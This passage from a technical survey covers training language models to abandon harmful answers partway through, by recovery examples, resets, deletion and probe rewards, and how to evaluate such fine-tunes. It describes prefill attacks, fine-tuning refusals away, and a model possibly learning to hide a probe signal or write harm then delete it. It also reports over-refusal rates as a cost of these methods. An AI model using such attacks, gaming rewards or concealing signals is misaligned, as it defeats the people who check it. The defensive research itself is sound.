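| Joint generation alone | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Full system, original model on the "safe" path | 38.0% | 43.3% | 42.4% |

The twin alone did better than the full system at every length. When the original model replaced the twin on the path for inputs the classifier labelled safe, harmful responses rose to around 40%, so the classifier must have mislabelled at least a third of these harmful openings. The system can handle these errors only because the twin can refuse late.

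The extra machinery helps with disguised requests. On the type that the twin handled worst, the full system cut harmful responses from 6.6% to zero. It also scored almost the same as the original model on mathematics and slightly lower on general conversation. Fang and colleagues didn't report testing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a classifier with a fixed refusal could easily reject. For harmful openings, the protection came from the recovery examples, and routing removed some of it.

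## Training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer

Ordinary refusal data doesn't give a model practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer, so researchers have tried several ways to add it. Most of these include the harmful text as context but exclude it from the loss, so that training never rewards the model for writing it. The table shows how three of these methods would treat the bakery's secret recipe.

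| Training example | What the model reads | What it learns to write next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal | The request | "Sorry, I can't share that recipe." |
| Recovery example | The request, then "Zest two lemons. Beat the butter" | "Sorry, I can't share that recipe." |
| Refusal target at every position | The request, then the whole recipe, one token at a time | "Sorry", at every token |
| Reset | The request, then "Zest two lemons." | A reset token, then "Sorry, I can't share that recipe." |

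### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues made their recovery examples from 256 triples, each consisting of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. For each example they drew a random number *k* and put the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was anywhere from 1 to 100. Averaged over the data, the loss is

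$$\mathcal{L} = -0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; 0.8\,\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal. In the second term, *x*′ is a harmless instruction and *y*′ is the model's answer to it before this training, so the term trains the model to keep answering such requests the same way.

The training examples read strangely because a refusal can interrupt a sentence, as in "Zest two lemons. Beat the butter Sorry, I can't share that recipe." Developers have to construct such text on purpose.

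Meta hasn't published the full training recipe for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the researchers trained the released model further instead of aligning a base model from scratch. They then ran the prefix test on their 330 harmful instructions:

| Tokens of harmful opening | Harmful responses, original model | Harmful responses, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
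| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also helped against attacks that didn't supply the start of the answer. On the same instructions, attacks that varied the sampling settings to find a harmful answer succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 54.9%. An automated search for wording that gets past refusal succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the prefix test.

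The training made the model slightly less helpful. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Openings longer than the training ones

All four openings in that test were within the range of 1 to 100 tokens that the training had covered. Lyu and colleagues went further with their two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals after exactly 50 harmful tokens. These are the shares of answers with no refusal phrase:

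| Tokens of harmful opening | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 9.0% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 20.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The recovery-trained model still refused far more often after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, twice the length it had trained on, but its failure rate rose to about a fifth.

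At greater depths the effect weakens further. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused only 47% to 61% of the time when it was 500 tokens into a harmful answer, though the ordinary model almost never refused at that depth. A team that trains on short openings should therefore not assume that the model can stop anywhere, and should test at depths well beyond those in its training data.

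### A refusal target at every position

A recovery example teaches a single switch from harmful text to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* adds a second term to the loss, which asks for a refusal at every position of the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P_\theta(\text{"sorry"} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term uses a recovery example, with an opening of any length up to the full harmful answer. The second rewards the model for giving a high probability to "sorry" as the next token at every position in that answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 places to train the model to stop. This adds little computation, because a transformer already predicts the next token at every position when it processes a text. As in recovery training, neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

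The researchers call the method decoupled refusal training. They used 3,000 harmful requests alongside 60,000 ordinary instructions, and tested each term separately on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. Human reviewers judged the answers to six types of disguised request. The table gives the average and two of the types:

| Training | Harmful responses, average of six types | Text to complete | Code to complete |
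|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Recovery term only | 47.3% | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| Every-position term only | 14.6% | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both | 8.8% | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Most of the gain came from the every-position term. The recovery term helped a lot when the request was framed as text to complete, but it didn't help at all when the request was framed as code, where the harmful request becomes apparent only partway through the answer. DPO on the same safety data didn't improve the results on code either, so showing the model complete harmful answers isn't enough by itself.

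The every-position term could help because it covers more positions or because it pushes the model towards "sorry" far more often, but the comparison doesn't separate these effects. Testing a version that gives a single recovery target the same total weight would show whether covering more positions matters.

The share of refusal words that came after the start of the answer rose from about 20% to between 50% and 55%, and models trained with the every-position term often refused beyond the thirtieth token. Most of these late refusals still came before any harmful step. A typical one agreed to help, introduced the steps and then apologised before giving any. When the researchers rescored the answers and counted any harmful step as a failure, the results barely changed in almost all cases.

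The average score on tests of general ability, covering mathematics, exams and instruction-following, fell only slightly when the researchers started from the base model, from 81.9 to 81.4. It fell somewhat more, from 89.3 to 87.0, when they applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already aligned.

### Discarding the unsafe start

A refusal that comes partway through an answer does not remove the harmful text already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) address this by training models to produce a special reset token. When the token appears, the software discards everything before it and gives the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help the model recognise what went wrong.

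Training starts with supervised examples. Write *u* for the unsafe start of a harmful answer, ρ for the reset token and *s* for a safe answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\rho, s \mid x, u) \;-\; \log p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe start and then answer safely. The second trains it on an ordinary safe example. The researchers tried random places to cut a harmful answer until a guard model classified the text before the cut as unsafe, so that the model wouldn't learn to reset before anything was wrong.

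They then used DPO with two kinds of preference pair:

| The answer so far | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe start | Reset, then a safe answer | The rest of the harmful answer |
| Safe start | The rest of the safe answer | Reset, then a harmful answer |

The two answers in a pair begin with the same text. DPO depends on the difference between their gains in log-probability, so the shared start cancels out. For the first kind of pair, with *v* as the rest of the harmful answer,

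$$g_{\text{chosen}} - g_{\text{rejected}} = g(\rho, s \mid x, u) - g(v \mid x, u)$$

The training therefore neither encourages nor discourages the unsafe start. It only changes what the model does next.

The researchers tested two base models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on 1,033 harmful requests:

| Model | Training | Harmful responses | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Supervised, no resets | 5.3% | – |
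| | Supervised, with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| | Supervised and DPO, no resets | 5.2% | – |
| | Supervised and DPO, with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma | Supervised, no resets | 10.6% | – |
| | Supervised, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| | Supervised and DPO, no resets | 10.8% | – |
| | Supervised and DPO, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The abstract puts Llama's improvement at 6.1% to 1.5%, but 6.1% is Gemma's final rate. Like for like, Llama went from 5.2% to 1.5%.

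With supervised training alone, Llama reset on only about two of the 1,033 requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, and it gave harmful answers to about 50. When the researchers supplied a compliant opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time. One explanation is that the requests a model answers harmfully by itself are mostly ones it doesn't recognise as harmful, so it doesn't reset. A supplied opening also makes it start answering requests that it easily recognises as harmful. Good results in a prefix test may therefore be weak evidence that a model will stop harmful answers it starts by itself.

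After DPO, resets became much more common, and Llama gave harmful responses to only 2.6% of requests with a supplied opening, compared with 85.0% for the model without resets. The method also reduced the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama in ten samples at a temperature of 1, from 66% to 16%.

A reset doesn't guarantee that the next attempt is safe. When an automated method reworded the requests, Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers, but 37.0% were still harmful. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 21.5% were harmful despite a reset. A service can avoid this by returning a fixed refusal after any reset, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

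### Resets that nobody needed

Llama reset on half of the requests, but without resets it would have given harmful answers to only about one in twenty, so many of the resets must have been unnecessary. In one example from the paper, the model declines, resets and then declines again in different words.

The second kind of preference pair probably contributes to this. Its rejected answer resets and then gives harmful content, so the model can satisfy the pair by avoiding the harmful content without becoming less likely to reset. A pair whose rejected answer resets and then gives a different safe answer would penalise the reset itself. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but didn't try it.

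Unnecessary resets slow the system down. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first token of the answer they received, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Developers can reduce the delay by lowering the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5, which divides the odds of a reset by about 150, removed most of the delay with similar safety, but subtracting 20 doubled the harmful-response rate. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset, so the delay was small.

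### Resets and streaming

Backtracking conflicts with streaming, because the user may read the unsafe start before the model discards it. Holding back a little text only partly solves this, since a reset can come at any point until the answer ends. The one-second delay is therefore optimistic for a streaming service. It measures the wait for the first token that survives, but there is no way to tell when a token arrives whether it will survive.

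A compromise is to hold back only the most recent text. This works if the model resets soon after the harm begins, but if it resets too late, the user will already have seen some of the harmful text.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

A full reset also discards useful text when a long answer contains only one harmful sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace just the harmful passage. The model writes a marker, copies the harmful passage, writes a second marker and then writes a replacement, which the software swaps in. When answers opened with harmful text, the rate of harmful responses from four small Gemma and Llama models fell from 61–77% to 5–6.3%.

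Unlike the other methods, *BSAFE* includes harmful text in the loss, because the model has to learn to copy the passage. It includes only the harmful text between the two markers. However, the copying takes time and makes the harmful text appear twice in the output.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaced the copying with a short command. The model outputs the type of harm and the number of tokens to delete, then continues from the last safe point. This saved about 70 tokens per correction. Deletion also suits streaming better than a full reset, because the service needs a buffer only as long as the deleted passage. If the buffer holds 50 tokens and the model deletes 80, the user has already seen the first 30.

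The newer method also uses better supervised data. When models were trained on data made the *BSAFE* way, a judge preferred their answers to ordinary questions over a standard model's only 28.2% of the time. The new data start from the model's own safe answers, with a harmful passage inserted where it fits, so the correct place to return to and the correct continuation are known in advance. With these data, the win rate rose to 49.4%. The published formula omits the inserted passage from the context, which as written would teach the model to delete harmless text. But the researchers describe the passage as masked, so the model presumably reads it without learning to write it.

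### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Supervised examples show a model other people's harmful text, or text that someone has inserted. Reinforcement learning can train it on what it writes itself. In the second stage of their training, Sel and colleagues had a language-model critic read each complete answer and assign one of these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gave a safe answer and deleted nothing | +1 |
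| Deleted a harmful passage and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Gave harmful content and deleted nothing | −1 |

They compared the result with models that had only the supervised stage, on five Gemma and Llama models of up to 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Standard model: harmful responses | Supervised deletion | With reinforcement learning |
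|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text placed in the middle of an answer | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |

The second stage made a large difference when the model had to catch its own mistakes, but none when someone else had supplied the harmful text, because the supervised examples had already taught the model to handle that case. Llama also had trouble catching its own mistakes after supervised training with resets. These results are good evidence that a model needs practice on its own answers as well as on prepared ones.

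The gain persisted with a less accurate critic. When the critic's accuracy on a small validation set was 82% rather than about 98%, the harmful-response rate on ordinary harmful requests was still only 2% to 4%.

The reward has a weakness, however. Writing something harmful and then deleting it earns as much as never writing it. Suppose a model's corrections succeed 95% of the time. Its average reward for a harmful passage followed by a deletion is

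$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-0.2) = 0.94$$

A safe answer earns 1, so the model gains only 0.06 by avoiding the harm from the start, and that gain shrinks as its corrections improve.

When Sel and colleagues stopped one of their models from using the deletion command, its harmful-response rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% of a model that had reinforcement learning without deletion. This suggests that the model still writes harmful text quite often and then deletes it, although blocking the command may disrupt the model in other ways. The result gives little support to their suggestion that reinforcement learning also made the models less likely to produce harmful text at all. Users of a service with a long enough buffer wouldn't see the deleted text, but anyone running the model on their own computer could.

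The training also takes far more data and compute than fine-tuning on 256 recovery examples. It used 300,000 supervised examples and about 800 GPU hours per model, 550 of them for reinforcement learning.

### Searching for the hardest place to recover

Recovery examples cut a harmful answer at a random point, which may be an easy place to stop. Lyu and colleagues look for a hard one. For each training example, they construct 32 partly written answers containing harmful text and choose the one from which the model is most inclined to continue. The score for a partly written answer τ is

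$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

*H* is the average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation, and *R* is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. The model then trains to write a refusal starting from the highest-scoring τ, using the standard supervised loss on the refusal's tokens.

For harmful openings, the new training was no better than ordinary recovery examples. After 100 tokens, 21.2% of answers contained no refusal phrase, compared with 20.9% for recovery examples. But a model can also begin a refusal and then continue with harmful content. In that case, the new training reduced failures to 3% to 6%, compared with 18% to 34% for recovery examples.

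The second result shows that recovery at one kind of point doesn't automatically carry over to others. It doesn't show that the search was necessary, because the two methods also trained on harmful text in different positions. A fair test would compare the search with random selection from the same positions.

### Deeper refusal without recovery examples

The staged training of Kumar and colleagues uses ordinary preference pairs, with a complete safe answer and a complete harmful one. What changes is their order. The researchers first let the untrained model answer each request, then measure whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe or the harmful one:

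$$m = \cos(\text{model's answer}, \text{safe answer}) - \cos(\text{model's answer}, \text{harmful answer})$$

A pair with a high *m* is easy. Training goes through three groups of pairs from easy to hard, gradually adding harder pairs within each group. Updating DPO's reference model after each group lets the trained model move further from its starting point in the next stage.

The researchers also tested the components separately. The table averages the harmful-response rates in their prefix test over three models:

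| Training | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 45.3% |
| Easy to hard, in one fixed sequence | 40.8% |
| Harder pairs added gradually, one stage | 33.2% |
| Three stages with a new reference, random order within each | 34.9% |
| Three stages with a new reference, harder pairs added gradually | 22.6% |

Gradual ordering and updated references each helped, and combining them helped more. On ordinary harmful requests, the average rate fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. Over-refusal stayed at or near zero, and general exam scores changed by at most about three percentage points.

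Still, the model failed to recover in more than a fifth of the answers that began harmfully, compared with less than 5% for recovery-trained Llama-2. The models, openings and judges differ, so the gap doesn't show how much better one method is than the other, but it would be surprising if reordering complete answers worked as well as direct practice at stopping. A team could combine the two approaches by putting recovery examples into the staged preference data.

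### Rewarding the model for leaving a harmful path

Zhou and colleagues argue that a compliant opening makes the model lose track of the request's harmful intent, so they first train a small probe network to detect that intent. The training data include the same harmful request on its own, with a compliant opening, with adversarial text added, and with part of a harmful answer. They train the probe to give similar readings for all these versions.

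They then start the model partway through a harmful answer, sample several continuations and reward each one relative to the group's average. The penalty for a continuation adds up over its tokens:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = -\sum_t \max\big(0,\; \cos(g_t, z) - \tau\big)$$

Here *g*ₜ is the probe's reading at token *t*, *z* is its reading for the original harmful request, and τ is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and harmful tokens have a similarity of 0.7. Each harmful token then lowers the score by 0.5, so a continuation with 40 of them scores −20 and one that stops after four of them scores −2. This teaches the model to stop earlier, which a single score for the whole answer might not do. A separate reward for general quality discourages empty or garbled answers.

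After this training, the harmful-response rates of four Llama and Qwen models in a prefix test fell from between 11% and 51% to zero. Requests disguised with code still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Scores on mathematics and truthfulness tests fell by at most 1.6 points, and some coding scores improved.

The results are strong, but the explanation has a gap. The researchers want the model's activations to keep showing harmful intent even while it refuses. But if the intent stayed fully visible, a long refusal would accumulate a penalty just as a harmful answer does. The method can work only if the probe's reading drops once the model starts to refuse, which means the probe must respond partly to the answer and not just to the request. If the probe reads the model under training, the model could also learn to hide the signal instead of refusing, so the team would need to check the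 model's answers with a separate judge.

Preserving the harm signal wouldn't be enough for a model that detects harm but complies anyway. For that case, *HARC* proposes coupling the harm signal to refusal.

### False stops and lost helpfulness

A model that can stop anywhere can also stop wrongly anywhere. If it has a chance *f* of a false stop at each token, the chance of at least one in an answer of *n* tokens is

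$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of stopping at each token, it has a 9.5% chance of breaking off a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens. In real models the chance varies from token to token, but a rate that looks tiny in a test of short answers can still matter in long ones.

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, decoupled refusal training raised over-refusal on XSTest to 64.0%, from 18.8% under ordinary safety training. Adding 200 borderline examples cut over-refusal to 18.0% but raised the average harmful-response rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. Over-refusal may fall less on other alarming-sounding requests, because the 200 examples came from XSTest itself and the researchers measured over-refusal on its remaining questions, which are similar in style.

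A complete answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process, probably works well as a training example because it gives the model a target at every token, and none of those targets is a refusal. It is the counterpart of a harmful answer with "sorry" as the target at every position. Ordinary instruction data also teach a model to continue answering, but rarely on subjects that sound dangerous.

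How much a false stop harms the user depends on the method. A mistaken late refusal leaves the user with half an answer. A mistaken reset delays the response by about a second if the new answer is good, and a mistaken deletion loses one passage. Backtracking can therefore tolerate more false alarms than recovery training, as long as the service replaces the discarded text with a useful answer rather than using a fixed refusal for safety.

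Most of the helpfulness results for these methods come from exams, coding problems and ordinary instructions. Those tests can show that a model has kept its general ability, but they contain few requests likely to make it stop. False stops on medical, legal or security questions could therefore increase seriously even if a win rate falls by only 2.3 points or a mathematics score stays the same. To measure false stops, a team can take good answers to harmless but alarming-sounding questions, cut them off at the same depths as in the prefix test, and count how often the model refuses, resets or deletes instead of finishing.

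## Deciding whether a safety fine-tune is good enough

A safety fine-tune is good enough if the model withholds harmful content in the situations its users can create and still helps with everything else. Checking this takes several tests, and running the cheap ones first saves money. Before starting, the team should write down the pass mark for each test, the judge and the number of attempts per request, because changing any of these can change the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance.

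| Test | A pass is evidence that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct harmful requests | The model usually withholds harmful content when someone simply asks for it | Rare failures, and answers that start in an unusual way |
| 2. Repeated sampling | Chance alone seldom produces a harmful answer to these requests | Other requests, and openings that someone else supplies |
| 3. Prefix tests at several depths | The model can abandon prepared harmful openings of the tested lengths | Longer openings, and harmful answers that the model starts itself |
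| 4. Answer formats | The model still withholds harmful content in the tested formats | Formats that users invent |
| 5. Over-refusal | The model answers harmless requests that sound harmful | How good those answers are |
| 6. Helpfulness | The model has kept its general ability | False stops on sensitive subjects |
| 7. Retest after further fine-tuning | Safety survives these tasks and training settings | Other tasks, and deliberate attempts to remove refusal |

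### What zero failures shows

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to *n* direct requests. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 330 requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.9%. At that rate, a service that received a million harmful requests would give about 9,000 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

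The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for any one kind of harm. The 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues used cover 11 categories, an average of 30 each. If a model has no failures on 30 requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

Small samples also make it hard to compare two versions of a model. If two equally safe models give three harmful answers between them, there is a one-in-four chance that all three come from the same model. Researchers often ignore this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

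The formula accounts only for chance in which requests were selected for the test. It assumes that the test requests resemble the harmful requests users will send and that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit for 330 requests rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. *ShallowDefend* compared six external judges on 3,738 conversations and found only moderate correlations between their verdicts. A team should therefore check its judge against human labels before relying on a small difference.

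Test settings may also matter. Qi and colleagues report a harmful-response rate of 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat in one experiment and 1.5% in another on the same benchmark. The team should test the model with the system prompt and sampling settings its users will have.

### Rare lapses and harmful openings

*ShallowDefend*, whose models write "comply" or "refuse" before each reply, gives a useful example of repeated sampling. It drew 12 samples for each of 104 harmful requests, using various sampling settings. A Llama model that had been told to use this format but not trained on it occasionally switched from "refuse" to "comply", and about two-thirds of those replies were harmful. The trained models almost never switched to "comply".

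That makes 1,248 samples per model, but they provide less information than samples from 1,248 separate requests would. With no harmful samples, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses would be 0.24% if every sample were independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the request, the test would amount to 104 observations and the limit would be 2.8%. The right figure is somewhere in between. Adding new requests lowers the limit more reliably than drawing more samples for the old ones.

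Prefix tests need fewer requests, because failures are usually more common. A reasonable set of depths is 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens, plus at least one well beyond the longest opening in the training data. With 100 openings at each depth, 8 failures at one depth would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the failure rate, which is precise enough to tell a model that usually recovers from one that usually doesn't. Some of the openings should come from harmful responses the model itself has produced.

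### Formats, over-refusal and helpfulness

Telling a model to answer with only a letter can almost eliminate refusal, so the team should repeat some harmful requests in every format its product uses, such as code, a table or fixed data fields. If a format has no place to decline, a failure to refuse may come from the product's design rather than the training. Adding a field for declining and repeating the test would show which is the cause.

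Over-refusal needs its own passing threshold, and the team should measure it on the same version of the model as the harmful-response rate. Otherwise the team could report the safety of a cautious version and the helpfulness of a more permissive one. Test sets for over-refusal are often small. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so a measured over-refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.

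Some helpfulness tests can't detect much of the damage that safety training does. *ShallowDefend* measured general ability with six standard tests that bypass the chat template, so the models answered without the instructions or format they use in conversation. After safety training, one Llama model's average on these tests barely changed, from 66.3 to 65.8, but its score for conversation quality, measured in the normal chat format, fell from 6.20 to 5.21 out of 10. The team should therefore run its helpfulness tests with the same template and system prompt as the finished product.

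### Retesting after ordinary fine-tuning

Customers and other developers often fine-tune a released model for their own tasks, which can weaken refusal even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on three ordinary tasks and again measured how often the models gave harmful responses. They also tried a constrained form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens close to their original values.

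| Model | Task | Harmful responses before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Task score, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| | Mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Dialogue summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 / 51.9 |
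| | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 / 98.6 |
| | Mathematics | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 / 63.6 |

Learning to summarise dialogues made Llama about 15 times as likely to give a harmful answer, but hardly affected Gemma. A team that retested Llama only after training it on mathematics would have missed most of the problem. The retest should therefore cover several tasks that customers are likely to train on, and repeat the prefix and over-refusal tests as well as the direct requests.

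Qi and colleagues also found that their recovery-trained Llama lost less safety than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still make the recovery-trained model unsafe.

### Holding the first tokens in place

Constrained fine-tuning changes how strongly each token in the new data affects the model. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives a target token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The method multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

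$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, *r* and the weight are both 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the token becomes more likely, the weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the second to fifth, and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning the task in the later tokens while its usual openings change little.

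Constrained fine-tuning also protected Llama when the new data consisted of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. It raised the harmful-response rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is further evidence that the model's refusals depend on the first few tokens of its responses. But the method preserves shallow alignment without deepening it, so a model could pass the retest and still fail the prefix test.

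### Holding the refusal signal in place

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. They freeze the aligned model and train small edits to its activations. Before training, they find a few directions in the activations that control refusal. They then penalise the part of each edit that lies along those directions:

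$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \,\big\lVert P_{\text{refusal}}\, \delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here δ is the edit, *P* picks out the part of it that affects refusal, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If activations had two numbers and refusal depended only on the first, an edit of (3, 4) would have a penalty of 9λ, and an edit of (0, 5) would have none. The model can therefore learn the task without penalty in directions that don't affect refusal.

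They compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Method | Counted as harmful | Rated at or near maximum harm | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LoRA | 34–39% | 40–44% | 81.0% |
| | RefusalGuard | 3.5–5% | 24–27% | 79.3% |
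| Medical questions | LoRA | 33–38% | 39–43% | 79.2% |
| | RefusalGuard | 4–5.2% | 24–27% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | LoRA | 34.5–39.5% | 41–44.5% | 82.7% |
| | RefusalGuard | 4.8–5.5% | 26–28% | 80.4% |

The first column of results looks excellent, as accuracy fell by only about two points. The second is much less reassuring because, after training with RefusalGuard, about a quarter of the answers received a harm rating at or near the maximum, although only about one in twenty counted as harmful.

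The refusal rate and the share of answers counted as harmful always add up to 100%, so at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as refusals despite a very high harm rating. Some of these may have refused and then given the harmful content, or one of the two measures may be unreliable. Until someone reads those answers, the results are good evidence that RefusalGuard preserves what its evaluation counts as refusal, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

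The penalty itself seems to matter. In a separate comparison on the same model, the share counted as harmful was 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest, the same as before fine-tuning. The strongest penalty lowered the task score from 78.1% to 74.9%. The paper's metrics don't include over-refusal or recovery after a harmful opening.

Both methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can require them, but someone who has downloaded the model can choose another method. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples was enough to raise the share of responses counted as harmful to between 69% and 75%. For an openly released model, a good retest result is therefore some evidence about accidental damage to refusals, but almost none about whether someone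 could remove them deliberately.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose a team has to choose between two fine-tuned models. Model A gives harmful answers to 0.3% of direct harmful requests and to 60% of those that come with a harmful opening already in place. Model B's rates are 0.6% and 8%. If a share *q* of harmful requests comes with such an opening, the overall harmful-response rates are

$$H_A = 0.3\%\,(1-q) + 60\%\,q, \qquad H_B = 0.6\%\,(1-q) + 8\%\,q$$

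The two are equal when *q* is about 0.57%, and above that B is safer.

| Share of harmful requests with a harmful opening | Model A: harmful responses | Model B: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.67% |
| 5% | 3.29% | 0.97% |

An ordinary refusal test would favour A, if it detected any difference at all. In 330 requests, A would give about one harmful answer and B about two, and detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 8,000 requests per model. B's advantage after a harmful opening is larger and would be obvious from about 30 openings.

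The break-even point also depends on how much harm the team thinks each kind of failure does. If a harmful answer after an opening did only half as much damage as other harmful answers, perhaps because the person who wrote the opening already knew part of the content, the break-even share would rise to about 1.1%. B might also refuse more harmless requests, which this calculation leaves out.

*q* is the hardest number to estimate because users can change it. People who learn that harmful openings work will use them more often, so past traffic is a poor guide to *q* if the product lets users write the start of an answer.

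### Who can write the start of an answer

In a hosted service, the company decides whether users can write the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for earlier Claude models, recommended doing this to control the answer's format. Anthropic has since withdrawn the option. Its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models reject part-written answers and tells developers to use the system prompt instead. The models also reject requests that force a tool call, which was another way for developers to restrict the form of a response.

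This brings *q* close to zero for openings that users supply directly. But *q* also includes harmful openings that the model writes itself, so the company still needs to know how the model continues after writing one.

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the start of the answer, the chat template and the sampling settings. For a person who wants harmful content and knows how to supply an opening, *q* can be 100%. Model B is then clearly the better one to release, but with an 8% failure rate it gives little protection against someone who can try many openings or fine-tune the refusals away. The developer should also assess how dangerous the model would be without refusals.

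Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers several parts of the plan, with separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests and longer conversations. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the general safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions from Anthropic's chat service.

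That improvement shows why a team should test the model both alone and inside the finished service. Only testing the model alone measures the effect of refusal training, but testing it inside the service is closer to what users will experience. Anthropic also tests susceptibility to prefilled text, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.

### What the training should aim for

Researchers disagree about what safety training should achieve, and this affects which test should count most.

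Qi and colleagues argue for depth, and their best evidence is that recovery training helped with several problems at once, from supplied openings to further fine-tuning on harmless data. A shared weakness at the start of the answer would explain this. Depth is also easy to plot and compare across models. But a token count is only a rough measure of danger, because 20 tokens can contain the bakery's whole secret or a polite introduction.

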